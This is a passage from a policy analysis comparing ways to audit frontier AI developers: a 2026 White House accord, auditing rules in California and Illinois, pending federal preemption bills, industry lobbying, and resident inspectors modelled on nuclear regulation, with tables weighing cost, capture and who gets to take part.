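Other parts of the Act do more for outsiders and employees. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and members of the public can report them too. The state must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Safety staff can take certain concerns to the authorities, and developers may not retaliate against them for doing so.

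### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an independent auditor or evaluator, and assigns an independent board committee to oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

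Under the accord, each company picks its own outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. The accord also doesn't define how much an auditor must be allowed to see. OpenAI could therefore cite its November assessments as support for its commitments even while Apollo was complaining about the assessments' scope.

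The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require the company to publish anything. If the committee does nothing about a bad finding, no authority can fine the company for breaking the accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

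The accord has some value because it publicly commits the companies to outside evaluation, so journalists can ask each one who its evaluator is and what the evaluator may see. It also says that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, so a signatory would find it awkward to oppose an audit requirement in principle.

| | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | What the public sees | After a bad finding |
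|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | The state designates verifiers, and a developer may choose one | The developer may | The criteria for designation, but no findings | No duty to act |
| AB 1405 (California) | Nobody, though the auditor must register | Usually the audited company | The register, but no findings | The report suggests remedies, which the company can ignore |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer, within legal limits | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | The state can sue, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
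| White House Accord | The developer | Not specified | Nothing required | The board committee should see that the company fixes it |

### Where the federal bills stand

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring safety audits of frontier models. The main bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal law, but she did not release the full text.

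Illinois has the only compulsory audit in the country, and it could disappear if Congress passed a weaker audit rule and overrode the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same two legislators that would have blocked state laws for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. Illinois law lets a developer comply with federal rules instead, but only if the state finds them equivalent, including on audits.

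Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* expects more attention to Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for independent audits before release and enforceable standards written by NIST. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making developers adopt risk frameworks, but is unsure what a divided government will pass.

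*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least 11 for the Senate to override a veto by Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Because either party would find it difficult to pass federal laws alone, the states will probably set the rules for some time.

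### What industry support shows

OpenAI and Anthropic have supported several of these measures, but the industry as a whole hasn't. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI backed the Illinois audit bill while trade groups opposed it. According to the news site Tech Jacks Solutions, amendments to the bill came from direct negotiation with Anthropic and Senate Republicans.

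A developer's support shows that it can accept the law, or prefers it to what might be passed instead. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws share nearly identical definitions, and that OpenAI has endorsed this model as the basis for a national standard. A company that operates nationwide saves money if every state has the same requirements. It may also hope that a state with a model to copy won't write a tougher law.

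Raising rivals' costs is a less convincing explanation, because the Illinois audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a start-up wouldn't have to pay for one. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suspected that large companies want their existing practices written into law, which fits Illinois better. OpenAI already publishes a framework, and the Act calls for developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". But it counts in OpenAI's favour that it backed the bill even though the annual audit is a new duty with a legal right of access.

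A developer's support for a law doesn't show whether the law is weak or will protect the public, so a reader has to look at its terms. The drafts would be worth comparing because they could show whether the negotiations with Anthropic strengthened the audit or widened the grounds for redaction.

A developer's later conduct is also evidence of whether its public support for oversight is sincere. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions with "broad stakeholder input". OpenAI could act on this by supporting guaranteed places for unions and consumer groups in California's working groups. If a company praised the Illinois audit requirement but lobbied for a federal law that overrode it and required no audit, its praise would look like a delaying tactic.

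### Resident inspectors in nuclear plants

Supporters of embedded evaluation sometimes point to nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant site. They are federal employees, so the plant's owner can't choose or dismiss them or approve their reports, and the commission publishes its inspection findings. The owner pays for the inspectors indirectly, through the compulsory fees that cover nearly all of the commission's budget.

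Resident nuclear inspectors have access much like what Altman promised evaluators. Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations gives them immediate access equivalent to that of regular plant employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. The owner must provide a free office, and staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. Researchers from METR and Redwood, by contrast, had an escort when they worked at OpenAI.

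An inspector who spends years at one plant learns how it runs but may also come to see its managers as colleagues, the kind of social closeness that Kwak describes in banking. The commission therefore limits an inspector to seven years at a site. The new inspector brings a fresh perspective, and the outgoing one knows that someone else will soon review the same records.

Rotating inspectors doesn't protect their superiors from industry influence, so an agency with independent inspectors can still hesitate to act. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Resident inspectors had been at the site for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff had prepared an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but then let it run into February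 2002. The commission's inspector general concluded that this decision was made largely to spare the owner money, a finding the commission disputed.

A nuclear plant's owner takes an inspector's complaint seriously because the plant needs a licence to run, but an American AI developer needs no licence to train a model. A nuclear inspector can also compare a pump's pressure with a written limit, whereas there is no agreed limit for how often a model may deceive its users. An AI inspector would therefore have to argue about what a finding means as well as whether it is true.

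Much of what matters at a developer is also located off its premises. A training run may use rented computers in several places, and an engineer can change it in an afternoon. An inspector would need standing access to training records, internal messages and computing logs more than an on-site office.

Rotating inspectors would also be harder. The commission can move people among more than 50 sites, but there are only a few large AI developers, and they compete fiercely. OpenAI would worry about an inspector who moved on to Anthropic knowing OpenAI's methods. American officials already face criminal penalties for disclosing trade secrets, which protects a developer more than a private evaluator's contract does. Because the technology changes so fast, a limit of two or three years might suit AI better than seven.

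Cost isn't a serious obstacle. Two inspectors at each of five developers, plus 20 supporting analysts, would make a staff of 30. At $400,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $12 million a year, slightly more than Congress allowed the American institute for 2024. It would be much harder to find 30 people who could do the job and wouldn't leave for a developer after a year.

### Comparing the options

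| Option | Public cost | Speed | Expertise | Exposure to capture | Outside participants it admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute with voluntary access | Up to tens of millions a year | Available now | High if it can pay well | High, since developers can end access and ministers can change its priorities | Researchers it funds or hires |
| Regulator with legal powers, as in the EU | Similar or higher | Years to set up, though the EU has done so | Takes time to build | Moderate, mainly through lobbying and hiring | Independent experts it appoints |
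| Compulsory private audit, as in Illinois | Low, since developers pay | From 2028 | Depends on a small market | High, since the developer chooses and pays | Qualified firms and non-profits |
| Approved but optional verifiers, as in California | Low | From about 2028 | Screened by the state | Fairly high, since developers can choose a lenient verifier or none | Universities and non-profits that qualify |
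| Resident inspectors | About $12 million in the example | Needs a new law and training | Deep knowledge of one company | Moderate, with rotation | Almost none directly |
| Voluntary accord | Almost nothing | Immediate | Whatever the company selects | Very high | Those the company invites |

The options that a government can start soonest depend most on developers' goodwill. They are worth using while the government develops better ones, but it should not delay that work to see whether they are enough. A voluntary institute can build the staff and methods that a regulator will need, as long as the legislature sets a date for giving the institute legal powers.

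Resident inspectors would be the best of these at finding what a developer doesn't want to show, but they would do little for anyone now excluded from oversight. An inspector's office has no role for a union, or for a Telugu speaker who wants to test a scoring system. The EU's approach is more open because officials can appoint outside experts, and could choose a specialist in discrimination as readily as a former employee of a developer. An agency could also reserve part of its testing budget for groups that have never worked with an agency.

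Illinois could get much of the benefit of a public inspector by changing its existing law. The Act already requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's costs of administering it. The state could add the cost of the audits to that charge, keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. The developer would still pay for the audit but would no longer choose the auditor, much like the factories in the Gujarat trial. The auditor could send its full report to the attorney general and the developer at the same time, so that officials would see what the public version leaves out.

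Legislators could make a smaller change for everyone else by writing that the state "shall" review incident reports from the public, as the law already says of reports from developers. A nurse who saw a model contribute to a serious accident could then at least be sure that an official would read her account.
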